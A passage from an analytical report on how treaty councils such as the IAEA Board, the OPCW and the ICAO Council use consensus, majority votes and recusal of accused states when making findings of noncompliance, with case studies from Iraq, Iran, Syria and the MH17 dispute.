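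Hooghe and Marks (2014) likewise link giving up the national veto to large membership. The founders' political systems seem to matter less. Blake and Payton found that how democratic the founders were had no significant effect. In *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, Tallberg and Vikberg (2025) found that the mix of democracies and autocracies was related to institutional design only in general-purpose organisations, which would not include an inspection body with one task.

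The data provide little evidence about the choice between a simple majority and two-thirds, because Blake and Payton put both in the same category. They also code the highest body of each organisation, which is usually the plenary rather than the small executive organ that makes findings. Posner's *Voting rules in international organizations* lists councils among the bodies that use majority rule, but the OPCW Council is an exception because it requires two-thirds of all members. Blake and Payton also did not code consensus explicitly, but Gould (2016) covers it in another dataset of decision rules.

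There is less evidence on deadlock. In a survey summarised by Forethought, people working at international organisations rated organisations that decide by consensus as worse at solving problems. These are opinions about performance in general. None of these datasets records which accused states had really broken their obligations, so they can't be used to measure how often a threshold leads to false findings or missed breaches.

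## Consensus and voting in findings of noncompliance

Treaty councils vote less often than their rules suggest. Most first try for consensus, meaning that no member formally objects. This is easier to reach than a unanimous vote because a government that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent.

### How consensus is made

On the IAEA Board, a few governments usually draft a resolution and show it to others before the meeting. The chair, a governor whom the Board elects for a year, asks delegations individually and by regional group which words they cannot accept. The drafters then remove or weaken those words. "Non-compliance" may become "failures" or "breaches", and a demand may become a request. If members cannot agree on even a weak resolution, the chair can read out a summary of the discussion, which commits them to little.

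Some bodies settle a text through a silence procedure, in which the chair circulates it with a deadline and it takes effect unless a member objects by then. The UN General Assembly used this procedure in 2020, with a 72-hour deadline, when the pandemic kept delegates from meeting. It makes adoption easier, since a government has to come forward to stop the text. In a meeting, the chair does much the same by asking whether anyone objects and then bringing down the gavel. Governments that stayed silent can still put their complaints on record. Findlay records that in November 2004 the United States let a resolution on Iran through and set out its objections in a nine-page statement.

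An objector's bargaining power depends on what would happen if the talks failed. If the sponsors could win a vote anyway, the objector can hope for gentler wording and perhaps a concession on something else. In 1995 the members of the NPT had to decide, by a majority of all parties, how long to extend the treaty. Canada collected more than 100 signatures for an indefinite extension, well over half the membership. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala, could declare the extension adopted without a vote because everyone knew it would win one. States with doubts obtained accompanying decisions on disarmament and the Middle East.

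### The Spirit of Vienna

Diplomats call the IAEA Board's habitual preference for consensus the "Spirit of Vienna". The Statute lets a majority of those present and voting make a finding of noncompliance, but the Board tends to vote only when consensus is clearly impossible.

Inspectors need the accused state to let them in, and a state may find it harder to refuse a demand that its friends have accepted. Consensus also spares governments from choosing sides in public, but it usually produces a weaker text. When the Board discussed North Korea's hidden waste sites in February 1993, the United States, Britain and France wanted it to insist on a special inspection, while Brazil, China, India and Russia resisted. The resolution they all accepted called for access and described "significant inconsistencies" in North Korea's declarations, but it did not accuse North Korea of non-compliance. The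 Board made that accusation five weeks later, by a vote, because it could not reach consensus.

### The findings from 1991 to 2026

The table lists the Board's main findings and referrals. Two of the cases ended without a vote. The table leaves out follow-up decisions on open cases. For example, the Board found further non-compliance by Iraq in September 1991 and by North Korea in June 1994 and February 2003, and it reported North Korea to the Security Council again both times.

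| Date | State | Decision | For–against–abstained–did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1991 | Iraq | Finding and referral | 31–1–3–0 |
| June 1992 | Romania | Finding in a chair's statement, reported for information | No vote |
| April 1993 | North Korea | Finding and referral | 28–2–4–1 |
| March 2004 | Libya | Finding, reported for information | No vote |
| September 2005 | Iran | Finding | 22–1–12–0 |
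| February 2006 | Iran | Referral | 27–3–5–0 |
| June 2011 | Syria | Finding and referral | 17–6–11–1 |
| June 2025 | Iran | Finding | 19–3–11–2 |
| September 2026 | Iran | Referral | 23–3–8–1 |

Iraq was an unusually easy case. It had just lost the Gulf War, and the Security Council had already ordered it to give up its weapons programmes. All five permanent members of the Council were among the 17 sponsors of the Board's resolution. Only Iraq, which had a seat on the Board, voted against, while Cuba, Nigeria and Tunisia abstained. Two years later, China and Libya opposed the finding against North Korea, and India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstained.

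Romania and Libya had both disclosed their own violations. Romania's new government discovered that the Ceaușescu regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, and asked the IAEA to inspect. Libya announced in December 2003 that it was giving up a weapons programme that included enrichment equipment and bomb designs. The Board praised Libya's cooperation in the same resolution that found it in non-compliance. Findlay suggests that some governments also hoped this mild treatment would encourage Iran to cooperate.

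The case against Syria was more difficult because the main evidence was gone. Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007, and Syria then cleared the site and put up a new building. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the original was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. Some former officials thought it was new for the Board to act on a best assessment without definitive proof. Russia objected that a reactor that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. Only 17 of the 35 Board members voted for the finding, while Russia, China, Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Pakistan and Venezuela voted against it.

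### South Korea and Egypt

South Korea told the IAEA in 2004 that its scientists had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. Inspectors also learned of older experiments, some of them on separating plutonium. Egypt had failed to report nuclear materials and facilities, some of them connected with work done 15 to 40 years before. The Board ended both discussions with a chair's conclusion instead of a finding of noncompliance, and it reported neither state to the Security Council.

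The arguments for leniency were that the quantities were small, both states cooperated once the cases were open, and the Board saw no sign that South Korea's experiments had continued. But Romania's plutonium had weighed even less than South Korea's enriched uranium, and Romania had also cooperated. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department at the time, argues in *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* that the Board spared South Korea at least partly for political reasons and so set an unfortunate precedent. South Korea had also been less open than its confession suggested. It had refused requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003 and had earlier denied the plutonium experiments.

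US officials were divided. Those who worked on Korea did not want an ally treated like Iran. John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, suggested that a referral could help South Korea show that it was not seeking weapons, though some suspected that he wanted a precedent to use against Iran. The US ambassador eventually told the Board that the violation was not worth reporting. Because the Board acted by consensus, governments did not have to record their positions, as they would have in a vote.

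### Iran from 2002 to 2006

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group said publicly that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, asked to visit, but Iran delayed the visit until February 2003. It then admitted that Natanz was a uranium enrichment plant and that Arak would produce heavy water, which some reactors use. Inspectors also confirmed that Iran had imported uranium without declaring it.

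In November 2003, ElBaradei reported that Iran had concealed many aspects of its nuclear work, "with resultant breaches of its obligation to comply" with its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's lawyers saw no difference between a breach and non-compliance, but several governments did, because a finding of non-compliance might oblige the Board to go to the Security Council. ElBaradei also reported that there was no evidence so far of a link to a weapons programme. This infuriated the US government, which had wanted a finding of non-compliance since June.

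The Board did not find Iran in noncompliance for another 22 months, mainly because Iran kept offering concessions just before the Board had to decide. In October 2003, Britain, France and Germany reached a deal with Iran in Tehran. Iran promised to suspend enrichment and to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The three governments told Iran that if it kept its promises, the Board should be able to resolve the matter. Goldschmidt considers these promises the main reason the Board did not report Iran that November. The Board settled for a consensus resolution that used ElBaradei's word "breaches".

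The deal ran into trouble in June 2004, when the Board criticised Iran's poor cooperation, again without a finding of noncompliance, and Iran resumed making centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In September the Board announced that it would consider further steps at its November meeting. The day before the secretariat circulated its report for that meeting, Iran signed a new agreement with the Europeans in Paris. Iran would suspend enrichment again, and the Europeans would not support a referral. That agreement collapsed in August 2005, when the government of the new president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, restarted uranium conversion, the step before enrichment.

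The Europeans now proposed to find Iran in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council immediately. Russia and China objected, so the sponsors removed the referral. The Board made the finding on 24 September 2005 but, in the same resolution, postponed deciding when to report Iran and what the report should contain. In November it delayed again to allow time for a Russian offer to enrich uranium for Iran on Russian soil. Iran rejected the offer and in January 2006 began removing IAEA seals from its enrichment equipment. The Board voted for a referral on 4 February.

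The delay brought benefits. Iran suspended parts of its enrichment programme, and for more than two years it behaved as if its Additional Protocol were in force, which helped inspectors uncover much new information. The eventual referral also had wider support than the finding. Board membership had changed somewhat between the two votes, but Russia, China and Brazil kept their seats, and all three abstained in September and voted yes in February. The support of Russia and China was particularly valuable because either could have vetoed sanctions.

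Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator, later said that Iran had also installed equipment at its conversion plant in Isfahan during the talks. A site at Lavisan, where inspectors suspected weapons-related work, had been razed before they could examine it properly. Iran stopped voluntarily cooperating with the Additional Protocol as soon as the Board referred it to the Security Council, which ended the inspectors' wider access. Peter Jenkins, then Britain's governor on the Board, thought that more members would probably have supported the 2005 finding if Iran had done nothing to correct its breaches.

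It is hard to say whether an earlier finding would have worked better. In 2003 the United States could not persuade even its closest European allies to support one, and the invasion of Iraq had made many governments wary of anything that looked like a step towards another war. ElBaradei also feared that Iran would follow North Korea out of the NPT. A narrow vote in November 2003 would probably have ended Iran's suspension of enrichment without winning over Russia or China. The case for waiting was much weaker by late 2004, after Iran had broken its first agreement with the Europeans.

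### Iran from 2025 to 2026

The Board made its second finding against Iran on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. The finding concerned uranium traces that inspectors had detected at undeclared sites. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), Western officials suspect the traces could be evidence of a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003. Iran denies seeking nuclear weapons.

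The resolution of June 2026 demanded information and access, but the Arms Control Association mistakenly dates the finding to that month. Murphy (2026) gives the correct sequence in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. By the time of the referral, Iran was also refusing to let inspectors return to the bombed sites or to account for its enriched uranium, which before the attacks had included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. That is a short step from weapons grade, and by an IAEA yardstick the amount would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

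The Board had also passed a resolution in November 2025 telling Iran to comply fully, with 19 votes for, three against and 12 abstentions (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Iran responded by formally ending an agreement with the IAEA on how inspections would resume, although it had taken no steps to carry that agreement out.

The votes of November 2025, June 2026 and September 2026 all fell between two General Conferences, so the same 35 states should have been on the Board each time. Yes votes rose from 19 to 21 to 23, while abstentions fell from 12 to 10 to 8. Russia, China and Niger voted no each time. A net four governments therefore moved from abstaining to voting yes while Iran kept inspectors out. As in 2005 and 2006, the sponsors gained support by waiting, though American and European lobbying may have contributed as much as Iran's behaviour.

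### Has support kept falling?

Findlay's evidence that the Board has become more politicised is a chart of four findings, in which the yes votes fall from 31 on Iraq to 28 on North Korea, 22 on Iran in 2005 and 17 on Syria. The 2025 finding on Iran slightly interrupts the decline, with 19 yes votes, two more than Syria's total but fewer than any of the others. If the five totals had come in random order, a decline at least this steady would occur about one time in 24. Yes votes on Iran alone also fell, from 22 to 19 for the findings and from 27 to 23 for the referrals.

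Five votes over 34 years are weak evidence of a decline, and the chart leaves some cases out. The Board settled Libya's case by consensus in 2004, in the middle of the supposed decline. The chart also omits the 27 votes for referring Iran in 2006 because it covers only findings. Support for other resolutions about Iran hasn't fallen steadily either. In November 2011, five months after the Board split over Syria, 32 members supported a resolution expressing concern about Iran's possible weapons work, with two against and one abstaining. A resolution in June 2022 won 30 votes, but one in June 2024 won only 20.

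A gradual loss of the Spirit of Vienna cannot explain swings this large and quick. The strength of the evidence, the wording of the resolution and the accused state's friendships all seem to matter. Findlay also mentions solidarity between accused states, such as Iran and Syria. Russia voted for the 2011 resolution on Iran but has opposed the recent ones, and its relations with the West have been very poor since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The record supports the more modest conclusion that findings against states with powerful friends now regularly divide the Board.

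### The OPCW and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the Conference of all parties to seek consensus on matters of substance. If the Conference cannot reach consensus, the chair must postpone the vote for 24 hours and keep trying. The Executive Council also worked mostly by consensus for many years, including in September 2013, when it approved the plan for destroying Syria's chemical weapons. Russia and the United States had negotiated the outline of that plan.

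Agreement broke down over who had used chemical weapons after Syria promised to give them up. In November 2016 the Council condemned their use by the Syrian government and by Islamic State. The decision passed 28 to 4 with nine abstentions, receiving exactly the number of votes it needed. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW had identified those responsible for several attacks, but Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in 2017.

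Britain and its allies then took the matter to the Conference, where Russia had no veto and a decision needed only two-thirds of the votes cast. At a special session in June 2018, the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The 82 states made up about two-fifths of the membership. Russia argued that the Conference was taking over powers that belonged to the Security Council.

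The new investigators reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017. In response, the Council voted in July 2020, with one vote to spare, to give Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the facilities used for the attacks. Syria did not do so, and in April 2021 the Conference took away its right to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in either body.

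The Conference decided that Syria would regain these rights only after the Director-General reported that it had taken the steps the Council demanded. That was unlikely until rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new authorities promised to cooperate and in 2025 let OPCW teams visit suspected sites that the old government had never declared.

### Treaties that rely on consensus

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate and no executive organ, so its members deal with accusations at meetings of all parties. Russia called such a meeting in 2022 to accuse the United States and Ukraine of running illegal biological laboratories. The two governments rejected the charge, most other states that spoke did not support it, and the meeting ended without an agreed conclusion. The need for consensus prevented the members from either endorsing the accusation, which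 few of them believed, or declaring it false.

Consensus also helped keep the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections. Its members spent more than six years negotiating a verification protocol until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The other governments could in principle have continued without the United States, but they did not. At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the members suspended the conference for a year because they could not agree on a final declaration.

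NPT members also review the treaty every five years. Their rules allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance if efforts to reach consensus fail, but in practice members do not put a final document to a vote. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the draft because of its plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the text over passages about Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had occupied.

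An accused state can use consensus decision-making to keep itself out of the text. In 2007 Iran held up a two-week preparatory meeting for about a week because the agenda mentioned "full compliance" with the treaty. The 2010 conference agreed on a final document that criticised North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal and did not attend. Iran attended, and the document did not mention its non-compliance, although the IAEA Board had found Iran non-compliant five years earlier.

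### Do divided votes make findings political?

Iran, Russia and China said in September 2026 that referring Iran "lacks a legal basis and risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". Iran's mission in Vienna complained on the day of the vote that the Board had again adopted a resolution "nonconsensually". The lack of consensus is a weak legal objection, because the Statute provides for decisions by majority. Iran also called the 2006 referral illegal, arguing that inspectors had never used the word "non-compliance". Goldschmidt replies that the word is irrelevant, since the Board found Libya in non-compliance after a report that did not use it either.

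Governments consider their alliances when they vote on findings of noncompliance, and sponsors choose which cases to press. When the vote is divided, the accused state learns that it has protectors, and the public has some reason to question whether the evidence is sound.

Consensus would not solve this problem. At least one member voted against each of the five contested findings in the table, so strict consensus would have blocked them all. In 1991, Iraq could have blocked the finding against itself. Only the findings against Romania and Libya, the two states that had confessed, would have remained. Consensus does not keep politics out either. The Board decided without a vote not to find South Korea and Egypt in noncompliance, and those decisions are among the most criticised in its history.

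A close vote also does not reliably indicate whether a breach took place. The finding against Syria had the least support of any, yet later evidence has tended to strengthen it. In 2025 the IAEA reported finding particles of processed uranium at another Syrian site, which it suspected was connected to Dair Alzour.

Goldschmidt would reduce the Board's room for favouritism by treating every special report on a state as a report of non-compliance unless the secretariat says otherwise. Findlay objects that this would make the process too automatic, but wants the Board to report every case to the Security Council, at least for information. Findlay's proposal would probably do more for equal treatment than a return to consensus, since the Board would at least have to report allies and rivals alike.

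### Are unanimous findings better obeyed?

At first sight, states seem more likely to correct their breaches when the IAEA Board of Governors finds them in noncompliance without a vote. Romania and Libya, the two states found in noncompliance this way, both did so. After the contested findings, North Korea built nuclear weapons, and Iran and Assad's Syria refused much of what the Board asked. Iraq's programme did end, but under Security Council inspections that followed a military defeat.

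This comparison provides almost no evidence about the effect of consensus, because Romania and Libya were already cooperating when the Board acted, and their cooperation made consensus possible. The seven findings in the table are too few to separate the effect of consensus from that of cooperation statistically.

Demands that the Board adopted without a vote are a slightly better test, since the accused state had not yet given in. North Korea rejected the consensus demand of February 1993 and announced its withdrawal from the NPT within three weeks. Iran resumed making centrifuges after the consensus resolution of June 2004 and ignored another in August 2005 that urged it to stop uranium conversion. The absence of a vote does not seem to have made either state much more willing to comply.

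Syria is the only case in which consensus and contested decisions against the same government can be compared. After the OPCW Council's consensus decision of 2013, Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, though it kept some of its programme hidden. It largely ignored the contested decision of 2020. But in 2013 the United States was threatening air strikes and Russia was pressing Syria to accept the deal, and by 2020 both had stopped.

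## Whether the accused state may vote

When a council decides by consensus, an accused member can block the finding against itself. Courts avoid this problem with the old principle that nobody may judge their own case. Under the same principle, an accused state on a treaty council would be recused, so it could argue its case but not vote on it. The principle fits councils less well than courts, because council members are governments acting on instructions and few are neutral.

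### The Mosul opinion of 1925

The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), had to apply the principle to a council of states in 1925. Turkey and Britain, which governed Iraq under a League of Nations mandate, both claimed the province of Mosul. The Treaty of Lausanne (1923) gave them nine months to agree on a border before the dispute went to the League Council. They did not agree, and the Council, unsure of its powers, asked the Court for advice. *Mosul Frontier* (1925), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, lists the questions: whether the Council could give a binding award, whether its decision had to be unanimous, and whether Turkey and Britain could vote.

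The Court replied that the decision would bind both states and had to be unanimous. Turkey and Britain could vote, but the Council was to ignore their votes in determining unanimity.

The Court kept the unanimity rule because the League's Covenant required unanimity unless an exception was expressly provided, and the Treaty of Lausanne provided none. It also thought the rule natural for a body of government representatives, whose important decisions would carry little weight without general support. For the parties' votes, it borrowed the rule in Article 15 of the Covenant that a Council report on a dispute counted as unanimous if every member other than the parties accepted it. The Court also cited the "well-known rule that no one can be judge in his own suit", and reasoned that if the parties' votes counted, either could veto a decision that both had agreed in advance to leave to the Council.

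A commentary on the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog objects that Article 15 dealt with recommendations, whereas the Mosul decision was binding. Even Hersch Lauterpacht, an international lawyer who praised the Court's approach, admitted that it departed from the text's wording. The objection has some force, since a state that is denied a vote on a recommendation can still ignore the result. The Court also treated the Council's members as diplomats when it required unanimity but as judges when it discounted the parties' votes. Its practical reason for discounting those votes is still hard to answer, because Turkey and Britain had already failed to agree and requiring both their votes would have continued the same negotiation.

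In December 1925 the Council gave nearly all of Mosul to Iraq. Turkey protested, but accepted the border by treaty the following June.

### Recusal rules since 1944

Later treaties have usually written recusal into the text, for some decisions only.

| Instrument | Wording | Who loses the vote | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention (1944), Article 84 | No member "shall vote in the consideration by the Council of any dispute" to which it is a party | Both sides | Disputes before the ICAO Council |
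| UN Charter (1945), Article 27(3) | "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" | Both sides | Peaceful settlement, but not enforcement |
| Montreal Protocol non-compliance procedure (1992) | No party involved "shall take part in the elaboration and adoption of recommendations on that matter" | Both sides | Recommendations by the Implementation Committee |
| Prague Document of the European security conference (1992) | Action is possible "in the absence of the consent of the State concerned" | The accused | Political steps against serious violations |
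| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article IX | "Neither the requesting nor the inspected State Party shall participate in such a decision" | Both sides | Stopping a challenge inspection |
| IAEA Statute (1956) | None | Nobody | None |

The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council recommends ways of settling it peacefully, but not when the Council acts under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on sanctions and force. The great powers agreed on this division at Yalta in 1945, after the Soviet Union had insisted that permanent members keep their votes even in their own disputes. As a result, an accused state on the Council can vote on measures against itself. In May 1994 Rwanda, whose government was carrying out a genocide, held an elected seat and voted against an arms embargo on itself, which the Council adopted by 14 votes to one.

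Members can also avoid the duty to abstain by calling a matter a "situation" instead of a "dispute". Britain complied with the duty in 1947 by not voting when the Council recommended taking its Corfu Channel dispute with Albania to the ICJ. Argentina did the same in 1960 over Israel's abduction of Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires. Few states have done so since. Under the nine-vote rule, an elected member's abstention has the same effect as a no vote, but a permanent member that abstains gives up its veto.

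Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's Council can stop a surprise inspection, known as a challenge inspection, if 31 of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state facing it may vote, so if both have seats, all 31 votes must come from the other 39 members. Excluding the inspected state removes one likely vote for stopping the inspection. Excluding the requesting state has no effect on the count, because it would hardly have voted to stop an inspection it requested. No member requested a challenge inspection in at least the Convention's first 25 years, so these rules went untested during that time.

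The exclusion does not apply to other decisions under the Convention. An accused state with a seat on the Executive Council can vote on whether it has broken its obligations, and nothing in the text prevented Syria from voting in the Conference on its own suspension.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, excludes accused states at an earlier stage. A committee of ten parties examines each case and drafts recommendations. An accused state can join the discussion, but it can't take part in drafting the recommendations or adopting them. Exclusion from the drafting matters because the committee works by consensus, and much of the bargaining is over wording. The full meeting of the parties makes the final decision, and the accused state votes there like any other.

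### Consensus minus one

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, now the OSCE, normally needed every participating state's consent to act. In January 1992 its ministers agreed in Prague that it could act without the consent of the state concerned in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments. Diplomats call this consensus minus one. The exception covers only political declarations and other political steps that apply outside the state's territory.

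The conference used consensus minus one in July 1992 to suspend Yugoslavia over the war in Bosnia. Every other participant, including Russia, had to agree. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the exception was of little use because Belarus could still object. An accused state therefore needs only one ally to block a decision under the rule. The Mosul rule had the same weakness, since every League Council member other than the parties kept its veto.

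### Accused states on the IAEA Board

Under the IAEA Statute, a Board member under accusation keeps its vote. The drafters evidently knew they could remove a vote, since Article XIX does so for unpaid contributions. The model safeguards agreement covers only states without a seat, requiring the Board to invite such a state to any discussion of a question about its agreement.

Iraq is the only state that has voted on a finding against itself. It cast the single no vote in July 1991, so if it had recused itself, the result would have been 31–0 instead of 31–1. Iran had no seat when the Board voted on its case in 2005, 2006, 2025 and 2026, and Syria had none in 2011.

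Iran appears to have had a seat on the Board during the first months of its case, until its term ended in late September 2003. On 12 September the Iranian delegation walked out, and the Board adopted a resolution without a vote. The resolution gave Iran until the end of October to account for its nuclear activities. If Iran had stayed and objected, the other members would have had to call a vote, which they would very probably have won.

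South Korea had a seat on the IAEA Board throughout its own case. In September 2005 it voted to find Iran in non-compliance, partly for undeclared experiments of the same kind as its own. The IAEA's tally lists it among the 22 states in favour. The Board's membership had not changed since the previous autumn, so South Korea was also a member in November 2004, when the Board decided without a vote not to find it in non-compliance. Egypt, whose case the Board closed in early 2005, does not appear in the tally.

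South Korea's seat is unlikely to have saved it. A majority could have overruled its objection, and its alliance with the United States probably counted for more. But a seat lets a government take part in the private bargaining over a text, and a rule that only barred the accused state from voting would not prevent that.

### The ICAO Council and flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council. They relied on Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which requires states to "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight".

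The procedure resembles a lawsuit, with written pleadings and oral hearings. In March 2023 a majority of the Council rejected Russia's objections to its hearing the case, according to a letter from the Dutch foreign minister to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2023). Russia withdrew from the proceedings in June 2024 and missed all the hearings on the merits. On 12 May 2025 the Council voted on the claims by secret ballot, with 22 members in favour, three against and ten abstaining, according to a second letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). ICAO announced that this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members. Nine days later the Council unanimously told the parties to start negotiating about the legal consequences, including compensation.

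The Council has 36 seats, but the Dutch letter counts only 35 members with a right to vote. The recusal rule took away the vote of Australia, one of the accusers, which GDN Online's *Moscow fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* names among the Council's leading air transport states. The Netherlands, also an accuser, had no seat at the time. The rule did not affect Russia, the accused, because it had lost its seat in 2022, when it received 80 votes and needed 86, as FlightGlobal reported.

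The missing vote made no difference. ICAO's ordinary rule requires a majority of all members, which is 19 votes, and the claims received three more than that. If the rule had required two-thirds of all members, the claims would have failed by two votes, or by one if Australia had voted for them. The ten abstentions are striking because the ballot was secret, so governments had less reason to abstain just to avoid offending either side. Some of the ten may have doubted the evidence or the Council's authority, or not cared enough to take a side.

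### Russia's appeal

Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025. It mainly argues that the Convention does not apply to armed conflict, because Article 89 preserves states' "freedom of action" in war. It also disputes the standard of proof, the attribution of the attack to Russia, the Council's procedure and the Council's power to order remedies, according to the Centre for International Law's *The International Courts & Tribunals Bulletin* (2025).

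The Council had answered the first argument in its decision. It accepted that force that complies with the UN Charter, or military operations that respect the law of armed conflict, would not breach Article 3 bis. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, goes further, arguing that a state that starts a war illegally cannot use that war to escape its treaty duties. Pezzano concedes that this argument would be hard to apply here because no authoritative body has determined that Russia was already the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

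Russia's complaint about the voters is more relevant to recusal. Its government called the ruling a "pre-arranged decision" (Australian Aviation, *Canberra slams Russia's 'deplorable' MH17 appeal*), and its foreign ministry describes the Council as controlled by the West. There is some independent evidence that politics alone did not produce the result. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found Russia responsible for shooting down the aircraft (Government.nl, *Russia responsible for downing of Flight MH17*). That court applied a different treaty, so its ruling supports the Council on the facts more than on the meaning of the Chicago Convention.

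The Council's decision has no effect for now, because Article 86 of the Convention suspends decisions of this kind during an appeal. The ICJ gave Russia until 29 June 2026 to file its written case, and Australia and the Netherlands have until 29 January 2027 to reply. Russia's foreign ministry said in November 2026 that it had raised nine grounds and that the case had reached the merits (ПРАЙМ, *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17*, 2026). Hearings follow the written stage, and a senior Russian diplomat said they tend to take a long time (РИА Новости, *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17*, 2026). A judgment is probably at least a year away.

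### When one vote decides the outcome

The next table shows when recusal would change a result on a 35-member council. It assumes the accused would vote no and an accuser would vote yes. Y and N are the numbers of yes and no votes from all other members.

| Rule | Excluding the accused changes the result if | Excluding one accuser changes the result if |
|---|---|---|
| Majority present and voting | Y = N + 1 | Y = N |
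| Two-thirds present and voting | Y = 2N or Y = 2N + 1 | Y = 2N − 1 |
| Two-thirds of all 35 members | Never | Y = 23 |
| Two-thirds of the 34 members still entitled to vote | Y = 23 | Never |
| Consensus | No other member objects | Never |

Under a simple majority, the accused state's vote can change the result only if the other members cast exactly one more yes vote than no votes. The narrowest margin in any of the IAEA Board's contested findings and referrals was 11 votes, in Syria's case.

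When a decision requires a share of all members, barring the accused state from voting does not make the decision easier to pass, because that state still counts in the total, as a member in arrears does. Barring an accuser, however, removes a vote in favour. A recusal rule that applies to both sides can therefore only help the accused under such a threshold, as it did slightly in the MH17 case.

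Calculating the share from the remaining members corrects this, though rounding sometimes leaves the threshold unchanged. Removing one member lowers the two-thirds threshold by one vote on a council of 35 or 41, but not on a council of 36, 51 or any other multiple of three.

Recusal is worth most under consensus, but it is also least reliable there, since any ally can object instead.

### Equality and powerful states

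Equality between states is a weak argument for letting the accused vote. Each council member has one vote, but a recusal rule still treats members equally as long as it applies to whoever is accused next. A better argument is that governments do not vote as impartial judges. A neighbour that fears the accused state's weapons can vote, and so can a customer that depends on its oil, so it may seem arbitrary to exclude only the state with the most at stake.

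International courts have faced a similar problem with judges' nationality. Article 17 of Refworld's *Statute of the Permanent Court of International Justice* barred judges from cases in which they had already acted, for example as counsel. But the Court let a judge sit in a case involving the judge's own country, and allowed the other side to appoint a judge of its own. A council could similarly balance the two sides by letting both accuser and accused vote, so that under a simple majority their votes would cancel out.

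Powerful states might also refuse to join a treaty whose council can condemn them without their vote. This concern shaped the UN Charter. It is strongest for sanctions and force, since enforcement against a great power could mean war, and much weaker when a council only issues findings. The Chicago Convention has barred parties from voting on their own disputes since 1944, and its 193 members include all five permanent members of the Security Council. Russia left the MH17 proceedings but remained in ICAO, and in 2025 it tried to win back its Council seat. It did not stand in November 2026, after Ukraine, the United States and European governments jointly opposed it, according to УНН's *Украина и партнеры дожали* (2026).

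ICAO's membership is imperfect evidence, because the Council decided no dispute on the merits in its first eight decades. Governments may have accepted the rule because they expected it never to matter. Still, a powerful state gives up very little when it loses one vote among 35 under a simple majority. If a negotiation stalls over this point, the other governments could let the powerful state keep its vote and lose very little themselves, as long as the council can decide without consensus.

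### Accusers and allies who still vote

Recusal does not make the remaining voters impartial. Malaysia, whose airline lost the aircraft, had a seat on the ICAO Council in 2025 and could vote because it had not joined the case as a party. It belongs to the five-country team that investigated the crash, and in Government.nl's *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026) it joined Australia and the Netherlands in calling the Council's finding a major step towards justice. Council members friendly to Russia could also vote. Because the ballot was secret, it is impossible to tell how far loyalties influenced these votes.

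Excluding everyone with an interest in the case would cause worse problems. IAEA cases start from inspectors' reports and have no formal accuser, so a treaty would have to treat a resolution's sponsors as accusers. For the referral of Iran in September 2026, excluding the four sponsors would have left a vote of 19–3, still enough to pass. But 17 members sponsored the finding against Iraq in 1991. Without them and Iraq, only 17 of the 35 members would have remained, too few for an absolute majority of the Board even if all had voted yes. Governments would also soon learn to avoid exclusion by having another government sponsor the resolution.

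ICAO already faces a version of this problem. Russia has brought a case against 37 states over the airspace restrictions and aviation sanctions they imposed after its invasion of Ukraine. *Moscow's Diplomatic Moves in Montreal*, an article on the Council's voting rules, warns that the case may test whether the Council can reach a decision, because members that are parties cannot vote but the required majority stays at 19 of the 36 members. If ten members were parties, 19 of the other 26 would have to agree. If 18 were parties, only 18 members could vote, and no decision would be possible. An accused state, or one that wants to paralyse the Council, could therefore gain by naming as many opponents as it can.

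The article considers several changes but recommends keeping the present rule. Counting only the members entitled to vote would prevent the deadlock, but if 18 members were excluded, ten states could decide a dispute in which half the Council had a direct interest. Requiring a minimum number of yes votes would guard against this, but too high a minimum would bring back the deadlock.

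## Regional seats and the stalled enlargement of the IAEA Board

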